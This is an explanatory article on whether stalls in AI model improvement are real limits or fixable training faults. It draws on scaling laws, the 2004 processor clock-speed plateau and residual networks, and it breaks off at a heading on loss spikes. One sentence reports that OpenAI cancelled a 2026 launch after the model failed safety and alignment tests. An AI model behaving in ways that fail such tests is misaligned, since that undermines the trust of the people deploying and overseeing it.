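# Telling a Real AI Capability Plateau from a Fixable Training Problem

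## What a plateau is and what can produce one

Developers improve large AI models mainly by training each new one with more computation, more data and better methods than the last. Occasionally the new model is barely better than its predecessor. The developer then has to decide whether the method has reached a limit, so that further spending on it will bring little improvement, or whether something went wrong in training that engineers can fix. The two can look the same on a chart. A *plateau*, in the strict sense, is a lasting fall in the rate of improvement that more compute, data and competent effort do not reverse. A *training artifact* is a stall caused by bad settings, instability, numerical error or bugs in the training of a particular model, and it disappears when engineers fix the cause.

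In May 2025, Meta put off the release of Behemoth, its flagship language model, because engineers were struggling to improve it and staff doubted that the gains over earlier versions justified a release, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Capital Brief. The same report mentioned "training challenges". Crouse (2025), in *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch*, noted that critics inside and outside the company were asking whether large models in general had stopped improving. The published facts were consistent with either a general plateau or a training problem at Meta.

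### Training, loss and compute

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training sets these numbers in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model processes an enormous body of text and, at each point, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An algorithm then slightly adjusts the parameters to give the actual next token a higher probability. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. In *reinforcement learning*, the second stage, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempts that score well more likely.

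*Loss* is a model's average error in predicting text, so lower is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns some probability to "chocolate", and the loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 2.30 for 10%. The average over all tokens is the cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity. Researchers measure it on text held out of training because a model could otherwise score well by memorising.

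*Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) estimates it at roughly six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. By this estimate, DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations to train.

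### Why a healthy curve can look flat

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from size, data or compute. The version for compute is

L(C) = E + A·C^(-a)

L(C) is the final loss of a model trained with compute C. E is the irreducible loss, which remains at any scale because text is partly unpredictable. A is the reducible loss at one unit of compute, and the exponent a sets how quickly that loss shrinks as compute grows.

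*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Chinchilla, reports a fitted value of 1.69 for E. This corresponds to giving the true next token a typical probability of about 18%. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.050. With E = 1.7, A = 1, a = 0.05 and compute measured in units of the first run, the first model has a loss of 2.700. A tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.109, to 2.591. The next tenfold increase lowers it by 0.097, to 2.494, and the one after that lowers it by 0.086. To make the second reduction as large as the first, the laboratory would have to multiply compute by 13.5 instead of 10. Halving the reducible loss takes about a millionfold increase in compute.

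Every model in this example lies exactly on its curve, so nothing has gone wrong, but someone who paid ten times more for a gain of 0.097 might well call the result a plateau.

The numbers are illustrative, because the 2020 exponent came from a fit with no floor term. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes fits to six Pythia models with and without a floor term, and the exponents differed by nearly a factor of two. Many published charts plot the total loss on log-log axes with a straight line through it, but only the reducible part, L − E, is straight on such axes. The total loss bends as it nears the floor, E, so a bend away from the line may be what the law predicts.

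A better test compares the new model with a forecast made in advance. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI accurately predicted its final loss using a law of this form fitted to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). The report applies the law to "properly-trained" models, so a model that misses its forecast may have been trained badly, or the law may have stopped holding. The forecast can also be poor. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on runs larger than those used to fit it and found that its errors grew with the gap in compute. OpenAI made its accurate forecast from small models trained with the same methods as GPT-4, which outsiders can rarely do.

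In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026), the coding-model company Magic reports four runs with compute rising from about 10^21 to about 10^24 operations. Loss on private code falls from 0.246 to 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte (a unit that allows comparison between models that split text differently), so the gains are 0.024, 0.020 and 0.008. The last gain is also less than half the one before on held-out research papers and on mathematics. Under a steady scaling law with exact tenfold steps, the gains would shrink by a constant ratio, so the largest run seems somewhat worse than the earlier ones would predict. The law's slope may have changed, the settings may have suited the largest run less well, or that run may have used somewhat less compute than its round label suggests, and four points are too few to tell which. Magic fits one curve through all four and plans to continue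 scaling.

### Three curves that people confuse

Much of the argument over plateaus mixes up curves with different horizontal axes.

The curve *within one run* shows loss against training steps. It always drops steeply and then flattens. Kaplan and McCandlish's group fitted it with two terms, one that shrinks as steps accumulate and one that depends only on the size of the model. In this fit, loss levels off towards a floor that more steps cannot lower, though a larger model has a lower floor. They advised stopping large runs well before the curve goes flat, because the remaining compute lowers loss more when used to train a bigger model.

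The curve *across model sizes* has one point per finished run, with compute on the horizontal axis. The scaling law describes this curve, which is the most direct evidence of the three on whether pretraining has hit a limit.

The record of the *best released model over time* plots the top score against the calendar date. The research group Epoch AI keeps one on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. The record stood at 150.0 in August 2025 and 150.3 in October, then reached 153.1 six weeks later. Such a record is always flat between releases, and releases depend on management as well as engineering. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI called off the October 2026 launch after the model failed safety and alignment tests, although the company had expected it to handle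 more complex tasks with less human help. Anthropic's internal measurements, described in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scored well above the best model on sale.

Some series are hybrids, such as OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which plots the final losses of separate runs against dates. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Raschka wanted to see the same points plotted against training compute, and he was right to, because without that plot outsiders can't tell whether a method has stopped producing gains or a company has just stopped scaling it.

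### What can make a curve go flat

When the scaling law and the choice of axis don't fully explain a flat stretch, four possible causes remain, and each calls for a different next step.

| Cause | If engineers repair or retune the training | Other developers | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of the method | Little or no change | Those using the same method stall near the same level | Flat where they depend on that method; skills from another source can still rise |
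| Training artifact | Improvement returns, often at the same compute | Those with different settings keep improving | Most measures of the affected model fall short together |
| Slower inputs, or a decision not to scale | Little change until inputs grow again | Those who kept scaling keep improving | Loss stays on its curve against compute while going flat against time |
| Measure at its ceiling | No change on that measure | All crowd near the top score | Harder tests and loss go on improving |

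A loss curve can flatten near its fitted asymptote, E, and still be lowered by a better training recipe. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) equates the floor on loss with the loss of an ideal predictor. If a task requires a lower loss than that, scaling cannot achieve it, and the only remedy is to change the task. But the E in a fitted scaling law need not equal this floor. According to *Fast and Simplex* (2025), most new modelling and optimisation techniques change E but not the exponent. Since no technique can change the entropy of text, E must depend at least partly on the training recipe.

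Comparing models from different developers can also mislead, because laboratories copy each other. GPT-3, Jurassic and Gopher came from three different companies, but all were trained on about 300 billion tokens, which Hoffmann et al. judged far too few for models of their size. If all three had stalled together, it would have looked like good evidence of a capability limit, even though the cause was a shared choice to train on too little data.

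The same numbers show how a neglected input can imitate a floor. The Chinchilla formula has separate terms for parameters and data:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

If the data stays at 300 billion tokens while the model grows without limit, the parameter term vanishes, the data term stays at 0.25, and the loss never falls below 1.94. The same formula gives about 1.94 for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on more data. A laboratory that scaled only the parameters would see a convincing plateau, but training on more text would remove it. Data quality also matters. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the recipes and public datasets of successive years. They attributed a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency between 2019 and 2025 to better data and a 3.7-fold gain to better models. Their runs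 used at most 10^19 operations, so the split may be different at the frontier.

Training compute grows in large, infrequent steps. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI told TIME in November 2024, amid reports of a scaling "wall", that GPT-4 came 33 months after GPT-3 and used about 100 times the compute. Another hundredfold step might need a million chips, more than any cluster then had. A developer may also choose to use its compute elsewhere. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's explanation is that competition left OpenAI short of time, while scaling up the later stages of training on a large model needs long experimentation and a lot of good data. Outsiders who do not know about such choices will tend to overestimate the inputs and then interpret the missing improvement as a limit. 机器之心 reported that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that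 people often overestimate the compute behind its models and that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations each.

A measure can hide progress once scores reach its maximum. In OpenAI's own exam results, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both got 5 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement psychology exam, while on a simulated bar exam the score rose from around the 10th percentile of test takers to around the 90th. A measure can also miss progress when scores are not at the maximum. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Pretraining loss does not reflect that later stage of training at all, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In *At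 fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among openly downloadable reasoning models, capability at a fixed pretraining loss still rises about 52% as fast as the frontier of such models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. A flat loss curve beside a rising capability score therefore rules out an overall plateau, but not a real limit in pretraining.

### The two possible errors

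One error is to mistake a fixable stall for a limit. The developer then abandons a method that still works, or outsiders stop preparing for what it might produce, and the missed improvement comes later, possibly all at once. "You could hit a plateau and then hit extremely rapid gains," Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told TIME in 2024. The opposite error is to mistake a limit for a fixable stall, which wastes money and time on reruns, tuning and larger clusters that bring no gains.

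The second error is harder to correct. One successful fix is enough to show that a stall was not a limit, but after any number of failed fixes, a determined engineer can still suspect another bug. Evidence for a limit has to build up from many failures by people who tried different things and were skilled enough to have succeeded if a fix existed.

The people best placed to judge also have a stake in the answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2024 that his company would have "failed deeply" if it could not produce more powerful models. Ilya Sutskever, who said that gains from bigger models had plateaued, was running a start-up with less computing power than its rivals, and TIME observed that a breakdown in scaling would have suited his company. Both men may have been sincere, but a successful repair or a forecast made in advance is better evidence than either's opinion.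 A laboratory can look for a fault at a tiny fraction of the cost of the full run if the fault also appears in small models. If it appears only at full scale, distinguishing it from a real limit is much more expensive.

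## Processor speeds after 2004, a plateau that was real

Computer processors are a good example of a real limit because basic physics explains why their progress slowed. A processor works in steps timed by a clock, and its clock frequency is the number of steps per second. For two decades chip makers raised this frequency, so ordinary programs ran faster on each new machine without being rewritten. Around 2004 clock frequencies almost stopped rising, and the speed of a single processor has grown more slowly since.

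### Dennard scaling

A processor is built from transistors, tiny electrical switches that engineers combine into logic gates. Each time a gate switches, it charges or discharges a small capacitance, which takes energy. Leaving out a constant factor, the power this uses is

P = C·V²·f

where C is the capacitance, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency.

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and lower its voltages in proportion. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reproduces their results. In a typical new generation of chips, lengths shrank to 0.7 of their former size. Capacitance and voltage then also fall to 0.7 of their old values. The smaller gate switches faster, so the frequency can rise by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The power used by each gate becomes

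0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43 = 0.49

of what it was. The gate also takes up 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of its old area, so power per square millimetre stays the same. Twice as many gates fit on the chip, each runs 1.43 times as fast, and the chip gives off no more heat than before.

If the voltage cannot fall, the same calculation gives 0.7 × 1² × 1.43 = 1. Each gate now uses as much power as the old one in half the area, so power density doubles. To stay within the old power limit, the designer can run half the chip at the higher frequency or all of it at 0.7 times the old frequency. Either way, total switching per second grows by a factor of 1.43 per generation, down from about 2.9.

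### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor switches on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold. Its speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds that threshold, so engineers who wanted to lower the supply voltage without losing speed had to lower the threshold too. But a transistor still leaks a little current when it is off, because some electrons have enough thermal energy to cross the barrier. This leakage rises about tenfold for each 0.1 volt reduction in the threshold. At the historical threshold of about 0.8 volts, it was too small to matter. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 volts would multiply it by about 100,000.

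The quantity behind this is kT/q, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and q the charge of an electron. It is about 0.026 volts at room temperature and does not shrink with the transistor. Cooling the chip lowers it, but the National Research Council judged that for small and medium-sized systems the power and cost of refrigeration usually far exceed the gains. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues pointed out in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005) that Dennard had noted the problem in his original paper. They found that supply voltages had fallen slowly, if at all, since the 130-nanometre generation, which came just before the one Intel was using in 2004.

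By then high-end processors were also nearing the limit of air cooling, about 130 watts per chip. Clock frequency had been doubling with each generation, well above the factor of 1.43 in Dennard's rules, because designers were dividing the work into ever shorter steps (deeper "pipelines"). As a result, power density had risen about 30-fold, even while voltages were still falling.

### The growth record

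Lecture slides from Florida State University reproduce the best-known chart of single-processor performance, from a textbook by the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson. The chart uses the SPEC integer benchmarks, a standard set of test programs. The doubling times below follow from the growth rates.

| Period | Growth per year | Time to double | Main explanation in the textbook |
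|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1986 | about 22% | 3.5 years | Better chip technology |
| 1986–2003 | about 52% | 1.7 years | New processor designs as well |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years | Power limits, and too few instructions that can run side by side |
| 2011–2015 | under 12% | over 6 years | Partly the difficulty of splitting programs among several processors |
| After 2015 | 3.5% | 20 years | End of Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors per chip |

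Processors kept getting faster, but the rate of improvement fell and stayed lower, which makes this a plateau in the strict sense. At 52% a year, processors would have become about 28 times faster between 2003 and 2011, but at 23% they became only about 5 times faster. The 23% rate is almost exactly the rate from before 1986, so someone looking further back could have called the slowdown a return to normal.

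The figures are rough because SPEC has replaced its test programs several times. Since 2007, the fastest results have also come from software that automatically spreads work over several processors, so the true single-processor rate may be lower than the table shows. Sources disagree about when the slowdown began. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) suggests May 2004. Ekman, Warg and Nilsson, in *An In-Depth Look at Computer Performance Growth* (2004), found that growth had already averaged only 41% a year since 1996, "with signs of a continuing decline".

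Recent data show processor performance still improving slowly. The Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) fits a straight line to 9,161 benchmark results from 2017 to 2024, which means equal gains each year and therefore shrinking percentage gains. The post suggests faster memory, larger caches (on-chip memory) and better prediction of which instructions come next as possible sources of the gains.

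### Intel changes course

Forecasters were still extending the old trend a few months before Intel gave up on it. In February 2004, Marshall Brain (2004) noted on his blog that the Pentium 4's clock speed had more than doubled in about three years and said that 10 GHz by 2010 "would not be surprising". He also cited a 2003 presentation in which Intel forecast 30 GHz and 1.8 billion transistors by then.

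In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas and Jayhawk, its next Pentium 4 and the matching server chip. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* reported that the company would instead bring forward chips with two processors, or cores, by 12 to 18 months. In October Intel also dropped a planned 4 GHz Pentium 4 and stayed at 3.8 GHz, according to The Register's *Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium* (2004). But Intel met the transistor half of the 2003 forecast six years early, when it demonstrated a server chip with 1.72 billion transistors at a conference in September 2004.

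Intel's explanations conflicted. A New York Times report, quoted in MacDailyNews' *Intel hits 'thermal wall' with inefficient microprocessors* (2004), said the company had publicly acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall". Intel's president, Paul Otellini, said, "You just can't ship desktop processors at 150 W", according to CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion*. But IT World Canada reported that an Intel spokesperson denied that engineering or manufacturing difficulties had anything to do with the cancellation, and said that speeding up the dual-core chips simply made more business sense.

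### What an observer could have known in 2005

The hardware review site AnandTech calculated that the Pentium 4's SPEC integer score rose by 108% between 2000 and 2002, but by only 43% over roughly the next two and a half years. That sharp slowdown alone would not have settled whether the plateau was real, because the figures come from three chips by one manufacturer, far too few for a formal test of a change in trend.

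AnandTech made a good case in early 2005 that the fault was fixable. Intel had expected its latest Pentium 4 design, Prescott, to reach 5 GHz, but it reached only 3.8 GHz after numerous revisions and lost 35% to 50% of its power to leakage. AMD's rival Athlon 64 had nearly as many transistors and much less trouble. Upcoming insulating materials would cut some kinds of leakage by a factor of 100 or more. The reviewers concluded that Intel had gone "too quickly, too deep" with its pipeline and that single-core processors might still have a future.

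They were right about Prescott, but a bad design and a real limit can occur together. Leakage has two main forms. In one, electrons tunnel through the thin insulating layer under the transistor's control terminal, which better insulators help reduce. Kim, Austin and colleagues thought such materials could bring this form under control by 2010. The other is thermal leakage through a switched-off transistor, which Horowitz and colleagues said still dominated in most modern devices. It depends on the thermal voltage, kT/q, which a better insulator doesn't change. An observer who distinguished the two forms could have predicted that repairs would produce better chips without restoring the old trend. The National Research Council found that clock frequencies were still stalled in data up to about 2010.

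Earlier changes in technology were a reason to expect that another would solve the power problem. Naffziger (2006), a processor designer, told colleagues that "We've been bailed out by technology in the past", referring to two earlier changes in the type of transistor circuit. In the 1980s, when chips were overheating, the industry switched to a design called CMOS, which used about a tenth of the power of a similar older processor. Engineers had invented CMOS in 1963, so it was available when the industry needed it, but nothing comparable was ready in 2005. Many of the devices then in development also controlled the flow of electrons over a thermal barrier, so they would face power limits of their own.

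Other manufacturers were changing course too. eWeek reported that IBM and Sun had already moved to dual-core chips. AnandTech reasonably gave this little weight, because those companies sold servers, whose software divides easily among processors, so they had reason to switch anyway. Stronger evidence of a real plateau is that IBM and AMD had chips that ran cooler than Intel's, yet neither brought back the old growth in clock frequency. IBM's Power6 did later reach 4.7 GHz, which the National Research Council mentions as a possible exception.

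Spending more money could make processors only a little faster. Across Intel's processors from the i486 to the Pentium 4, with improvements in chip technology factored out, power consumption rose as performance to the power of 1.73. At that exponent, doubling the power makes a processor about 49% faster, which is less than one year's progress at the old rate, so keeping up that rate would have required more than doubling the power every year. The parts needed to power and cool an 80-watt processor already cost a PC builder about $32, according to CRN's *Hot Times Call For Cooler CPUs*. Intel was the world's largest chip maker and had staked its marketing on clock speed, so its decision to abandon two projects and disband one of its most advanced design groups is strong evidence that it could not solve the problem by spending more.

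The best evidence that the plateau was real was its mechanism, which experts had described before speeds stopped rising. In February 2001, Pat Gelsinger of Intel warned that conventional redesigns doubled heat and power, and discussed multiple cores as an alternative (The Register, 2001). An observer in 2005 could therefore check a prediction against the outcome and name the quantity, kT/q, that a successful fix would have to get around.

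### What kept growing

The limit applied to the speed of a single processor. Transistors were still shrinking, and Otellini said in *Keynote Transcript* (2004) that their density doubled every two years with each new generation. Chip makers used the extra transistors to put more cores on each chip.

Two slower cores can do more work than one fast core on about the same power, because a slower clock allows slower gates, which need less voltage. If a core's frequency and voltage both fall to 0.8 of their old values, its power falls to 0.8³, or about 0.51, of its old value. Two such cores use about as much power as the original and can do 1.6 times as much work. The real gain is smaller, because this calculation ignores leakage and assumes that voltage can fall in step with frequency. Shekhar Borkar of Intel estimated that two small processors could deliver 70% to 80% more performance, compared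 with 40% for one large processor.

Otellini put the speed of a PC in 2004 at five to seven gigaflops (billions of arithmetic operations per second) and expected a tenfold increase from parallel processing. In February 2007 Intel presented a prototype research chip that was designed for a thousand gigaflops and used roughly as much electricity as an ordinary PC processor, according to *Intel announces it's built a better microprocessor* (2007). Programmers still had to write software that could use the chip.

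Software was a serious obstacle to getting more speed from extra cores. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction p of a program can be divided among n cores, the program runs 1/((1 − p) + p/n) times as fast as it does on one core. When 10% of the work has to be done in sequence, 64 cores run the program less than nine times as fast as one. The National Research Council also expected multicore chips to reach power limits of their own within a few years.

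Training a neural network, however, consists largely of arithmetic that many processors can do at once. In the abstract for a 2018 talk, published by O'Reilly, Patterson noted that microprocessor performance had improved by only 3% in the previous year, while leading machine-learning researchers were increasing their training computation tenfold every year. Some of that increase came from buying more chips, and some from chips designed for machine learning, which he expected to improve faster than the rate Moore predicted in 1965.

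## Deeper networks that trained worse, a false limit removed in 2015

A neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers, each transforming the output of the one before. Adding layers had produced much of the recent progress in image recognition, but in 2014 and 2015 researchers found that beyond a certain depth, extra layers made the networks worse. Nobody could explain this apparent limit by naming a physical quantity, as processor designers could with theirs.

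He and Sun (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks at Constrained Time Cost*, measured this on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They took a network with nine convolutional layers (layers that apply small filters across an image) and added more layers like the last one, changing nothing else. The error rate fell from 34.5% to 33.9% with four extra layers, then rose to 34.2% with eight. They concluded that making networks still deeper by narrowing their layers would not be worthwhile. This was reasonable advice given the methods of the time, but a year later He and other colleagues at Microsoft Research showed that the limit was not real.

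### Why overfitting could not be the cause

In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) began with "plain" networks, which simply stack layers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a 56-layer plain network had a higher error than a 20-layer one, and a 110-layer one got more than 60% of the images wrong. On ImageNet, the 34-layer plain network had an error of 28.54%, compared with 27.94% for the 18-layer one.

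Overfitting is a common reason for a large network to do badly. An overfitted network has learned accidental details of its training images, so its error is low on those images and high on new ones. The deeper plain networks had a higher error than the shallower ones on both, and the 34-layer network had a higher training error than the 18-layer one throughout training, so overfitting cannot explain their worse results. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) calls the higher training error counterintuitive, since extra parameters should make a closer fit possible.

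Kaiming He and Jian Sun had already noticed that training error, as well as test error, rose as networks got deeper. In *Highway Networks*, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015) measured error on a training set of handwritten digit images to separate optimisation problems from generalisation problems. Their plain networks did very well with 10 layers and much worse with 100, even after a random search of 40 runs for good settings.

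The fault in the 34-layer ImageNet network appeared only when researchers compared networks of different depths. Someone who had trained only that network would have noticed nothing wrong, because its error was close to the 28.07% of VGG-16, one of the leading networks of 2014. Instability in large language models, by contrast, often shows up in a single run.

### A better solution that training missed

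A high training error can also mean that a network cannot do the task well. He and colleagues ruled this out by describing a 34-layer network that copies the layers of the trained 18-layer one and uses each additional layer to pass its input through unchanged. A convolutional layer can do this if each filter puts a weight of 1 on the centre of its own input channel and 0 everywhere else. The next step replaces negative values with zero, which changes nothing here because the incoming values are already non-negative. These networks also rescale each layer's outputs, but adjustable parameters can undo the rescaling. The deeper network therefore computes the same function as the shallower one and has the same error.

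So the 34-layer network has at least one setting of its weights that performs as well as the trained 18-layer network, but training ended at a worse one. The problem was therefore in how training searched for good weights, or in how long it ran.

Researchers usually suspected vanishing gradients. The gradient measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. The training algorithm computes it backwards from the output, multiplying by some factor at every layer. With a typical factor of 0.9, only about 0.3% of the gradient would remain after 56 layers, and the early layers would hardly learn.

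Kaiming He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause. Their networks used batch normalization, a rescaling step that keeps signals from dying out on the forward pass, and they checked that the gradients on the backward pass were a healthy size. The 34-layer network also reached a competitive accuracy, so the training algorithm was working to some extent. Training for three times as many steps did not remove the problem. They guessed that deep plain networks might converge exponentially slowly, and left the reason to later research.

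### The residual connection

Their remedy was to add a shortcut around every two or three layers, so that the output of each such block became

y = F(x) + x

where x is the block's input and F(x) is what its layers compute. The layers now have to learn only the difference, or residual, between the input and the desired output. To pass the input through unchanged, they only have to drive F to zero, which is much easier than finding the particular non-zero weights that a plain layer needs.

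| ImageNet error | Plain | With residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The shortcuts in this comparison added no parameters and almost no computation, so the difference comes from how the layers were connected. At 18 layers, where training already worked well without shortcuts, they barely changed the final error. With shortcuts, greater depth helped. A 152-layer network reached an error of 21.43%, and a combination of six residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet classification competition. On CIFAR-10, the error fell from 8.75% with 20 layers to 6.97% with 56 and 6.43% with 110.

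Srivastava and his co-authors had published a related fix several months earlier. In their shortcuts, gates with learned parameters controlled how much of the input passed through. In *Training Very Deep Networks* (2015), a 100-layer network of this type did more than a hundred times better on the digits than a similar plain network.

The mathematics of the shortcut helps to explain why it works. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, showed that if nothing else alters the signal on the shortcut path, the output of a late block L equals the output of an earlier block l plus everything that the blocks between them have added:

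x_L = x_l + F_l + F_(l+1) + … + F_(L−1)

The gradient at the earlier block then contains a term that comes from the later block without passing through any weights. If every shortcut instead halves its input, 54 blocks multiply this term by 0.5^54, or about 6 × 10^-17. A 110-layer network with halved shortcuts failed to train properly.

The same paper used the argument by construction a second time. A gated shortcut with its gate fully open is equivalent to an ordinary shortcut, so a network with gates should be able to do at least as well as one without. But when the gates started half open, test error on CIFAR-10 was 12.86%, compared with 6.61% for ordinary shortcuts, and training error was higher too. When the gates started almost fully open, test error was 6.91%. The two gated networks differed only in the gates' starting value, so nearly all of the shortfall came from a poor choice of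 that value.

### Was it a repair or a new method?

Residual connections changed the architecture, but later work showed that plain networks, which lack them, could also do much better than anyone had managed in 2015. Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, trained plain convolutional networks with 10,000 layers just by choosing the initial weights more carefully. That doesn't show that the extra depth improved accuracy, so *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) is stronger evidence. It reports training plain networks on ImageNet about as fast as standard residual networks, with a small loss of accuracy on new images. This took careful initialisation and a more elaborate optimiser, so residual connections were still the simpler remedy.

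Researchers have still not settled on one cause. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) compared the gradients for different inputs. In a simplified plain network before training, the correlation between these gradients halves with every layer, so in a deep network an adjustment that helps with one image is almost unrelated to the one that would help with the next. Gradients can therefore be a normal size and still be nearly useless. In residual networks with batch normalization and suitable scaling, the correlation falls only as one over the square root of the depth.

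Gradient size may also have mattered. Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* that in very wide networks without shortcuts, batch normalization makes gradients grow exponentially with depth at the start of training. They found that a single training step evens out the gradients considerably, which may be why the 2015 check found nothing wrong. The early guess about slow convergence also has some support. *ANCRe* (2026) cites theoretical work in which convergence slows exponentially with depth in simplified linear networks, and shortcuts reduce the slowdown.

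The argument by construction established in 2015 that training was at fault, without relying on any of these explanations. Engineers had a working repair years before theorists worked the explanations out. Ordinary troubleshooting was much less informative, because longer training and a search over settings had both failed, and those failures alone would have looked like evidence for a real limit.

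### The 1,202-layer network

He and colleagues then trained a residual network with 1,202 layers on CIFAR-10. It misclassified fewer than 0.1% of its training images, but its test error was 7.93%, compared with 6.43% for the 110-layer network, whose training error was similar. This time the results did fit overfitting. The larger network had 19.4 million parameters for 50,000 training images, while the smaller one had 1.7 million.

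The argument by construction applies here too. Because the layers of the two networks have the same widths, the 1,202-layer network could copy the 110-layer one and set its remaining blocks to zero, which would give it the same test error of 6.43%. But training only tries to reduce error on the training images, and the copied solution would have had almost the same training error as the one the optimiser found. The optimiser had therefore succeeded at reducing training error, and the larger network needed either more data or regularisation that favours solutions that generalise.

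Three months later, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016) added regularization in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* by randomly skipping blocks at each training step. They used all the blocks for testing.

| CIFAR-10 test error | 110 layers | 1,202 layers |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, 2015 | 6.43% | 7.93% |
| Huang and colleagues, all blocks active | 6.41% | 6.67% |
| Huang and colleagues, blocks skipped at random | 5.25% | 4.91% |

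With random skipping, the deeper network performed better. Much of the original gap had already closed in the middle row, where Huang and colleagues trained the 1,202-layer network for longer and used separate validation images to choose when to stop. So part of the apparent disadvantage of extra depth came from the original training procedure.

Overfitting alone may also have been too simple an explanation. In 2016, He and colleagues cut the test error of a 1,001-layer network from 7.61% to 4.92% by changing the order of operations within each block. The old version's training error had fallen very slowly at first, so very deep residual networks still had some trouble with optimisation as well as generalisation.

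### When the argument is unavailable for language models

The method is to prove that a better solution exists and then find out why training misses it. The same proof works for a language model when a developer adds layers and changes nothing else. Modern language models have residual connections, so a new layer with its output weights set to zero leaves the model's output unchanged. The deeper model can therefore match the original, and if it ends with a higher loss on the same training text, its training has missed a better solution.

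Developers rarely make such a clean comparison. With the same compute, a larger model trains on less text, and it may end with a higher loss for that reason alone. If the number of parameters is fixed, a deeper model has to be narrower, and a narrow model cannot in general copy a wide one.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DepthBench*, trained language models of about 400 million parameters in different shapes, tuning the learning rate (the size of the training steps) for each design. In the standard design, going from 16 layers to 32 meant cutting the width from 1,216 to 896, and the loss rose from 2.759 to 2.782. This resembles the 2015 result, but here the narrower layers could be a real limitation. Two newer designs improved with depth under the same limit on model size. One carries several residual streams in parallel, and its loss fell from 2.729 to 2.699. The other gives each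 layer direct access to the outputs of all earlier layers, and its loss fell from 2.751 to 2.718. Trading width for depth is therefore not harmful in itself, but these results do not prove that the standard 32-layer model has better weights that training failed to find.

Training error is also less useful as a diagnostic in pretraining. A model trained on most of its text only once has little chance to memorise it, so its loss on training text is close to its loss on held-out text. A disappointing loss is then unlikely to come from overfitting, but could still come from the optimiser, the data or the size of the model.

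The most serious restriction is that copying a smaller model only guarantees a result that is no worse. Image networks did worse than that, so He and colleagues could be sure that something was wrong. A language model that only matches its predecessor is consistent with the guarantee, so showing that a flat curve is a training problem takes other evidence of a better solution, such as a second run with the same architecture, size and data that reaches a lower loss. The weights from that run would prove that a better solution exists, but someone has to find them first.

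## Loss spikes and divergence in large pretraining runs

The deep image networks of 2015 trained smoothly to a poor result, but large language models often fail more visibly. In a *loss spike*, the loss jumps in the middle of a run and may fall back within a few steps or stay high. A run has *diverged* if its loss keeps rising and does not recover. Few people would mistake either for a plateau, but the faults that cause them can also raise the final loss of a run that has no spikes and finishes normally.

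### Two runs from 2022

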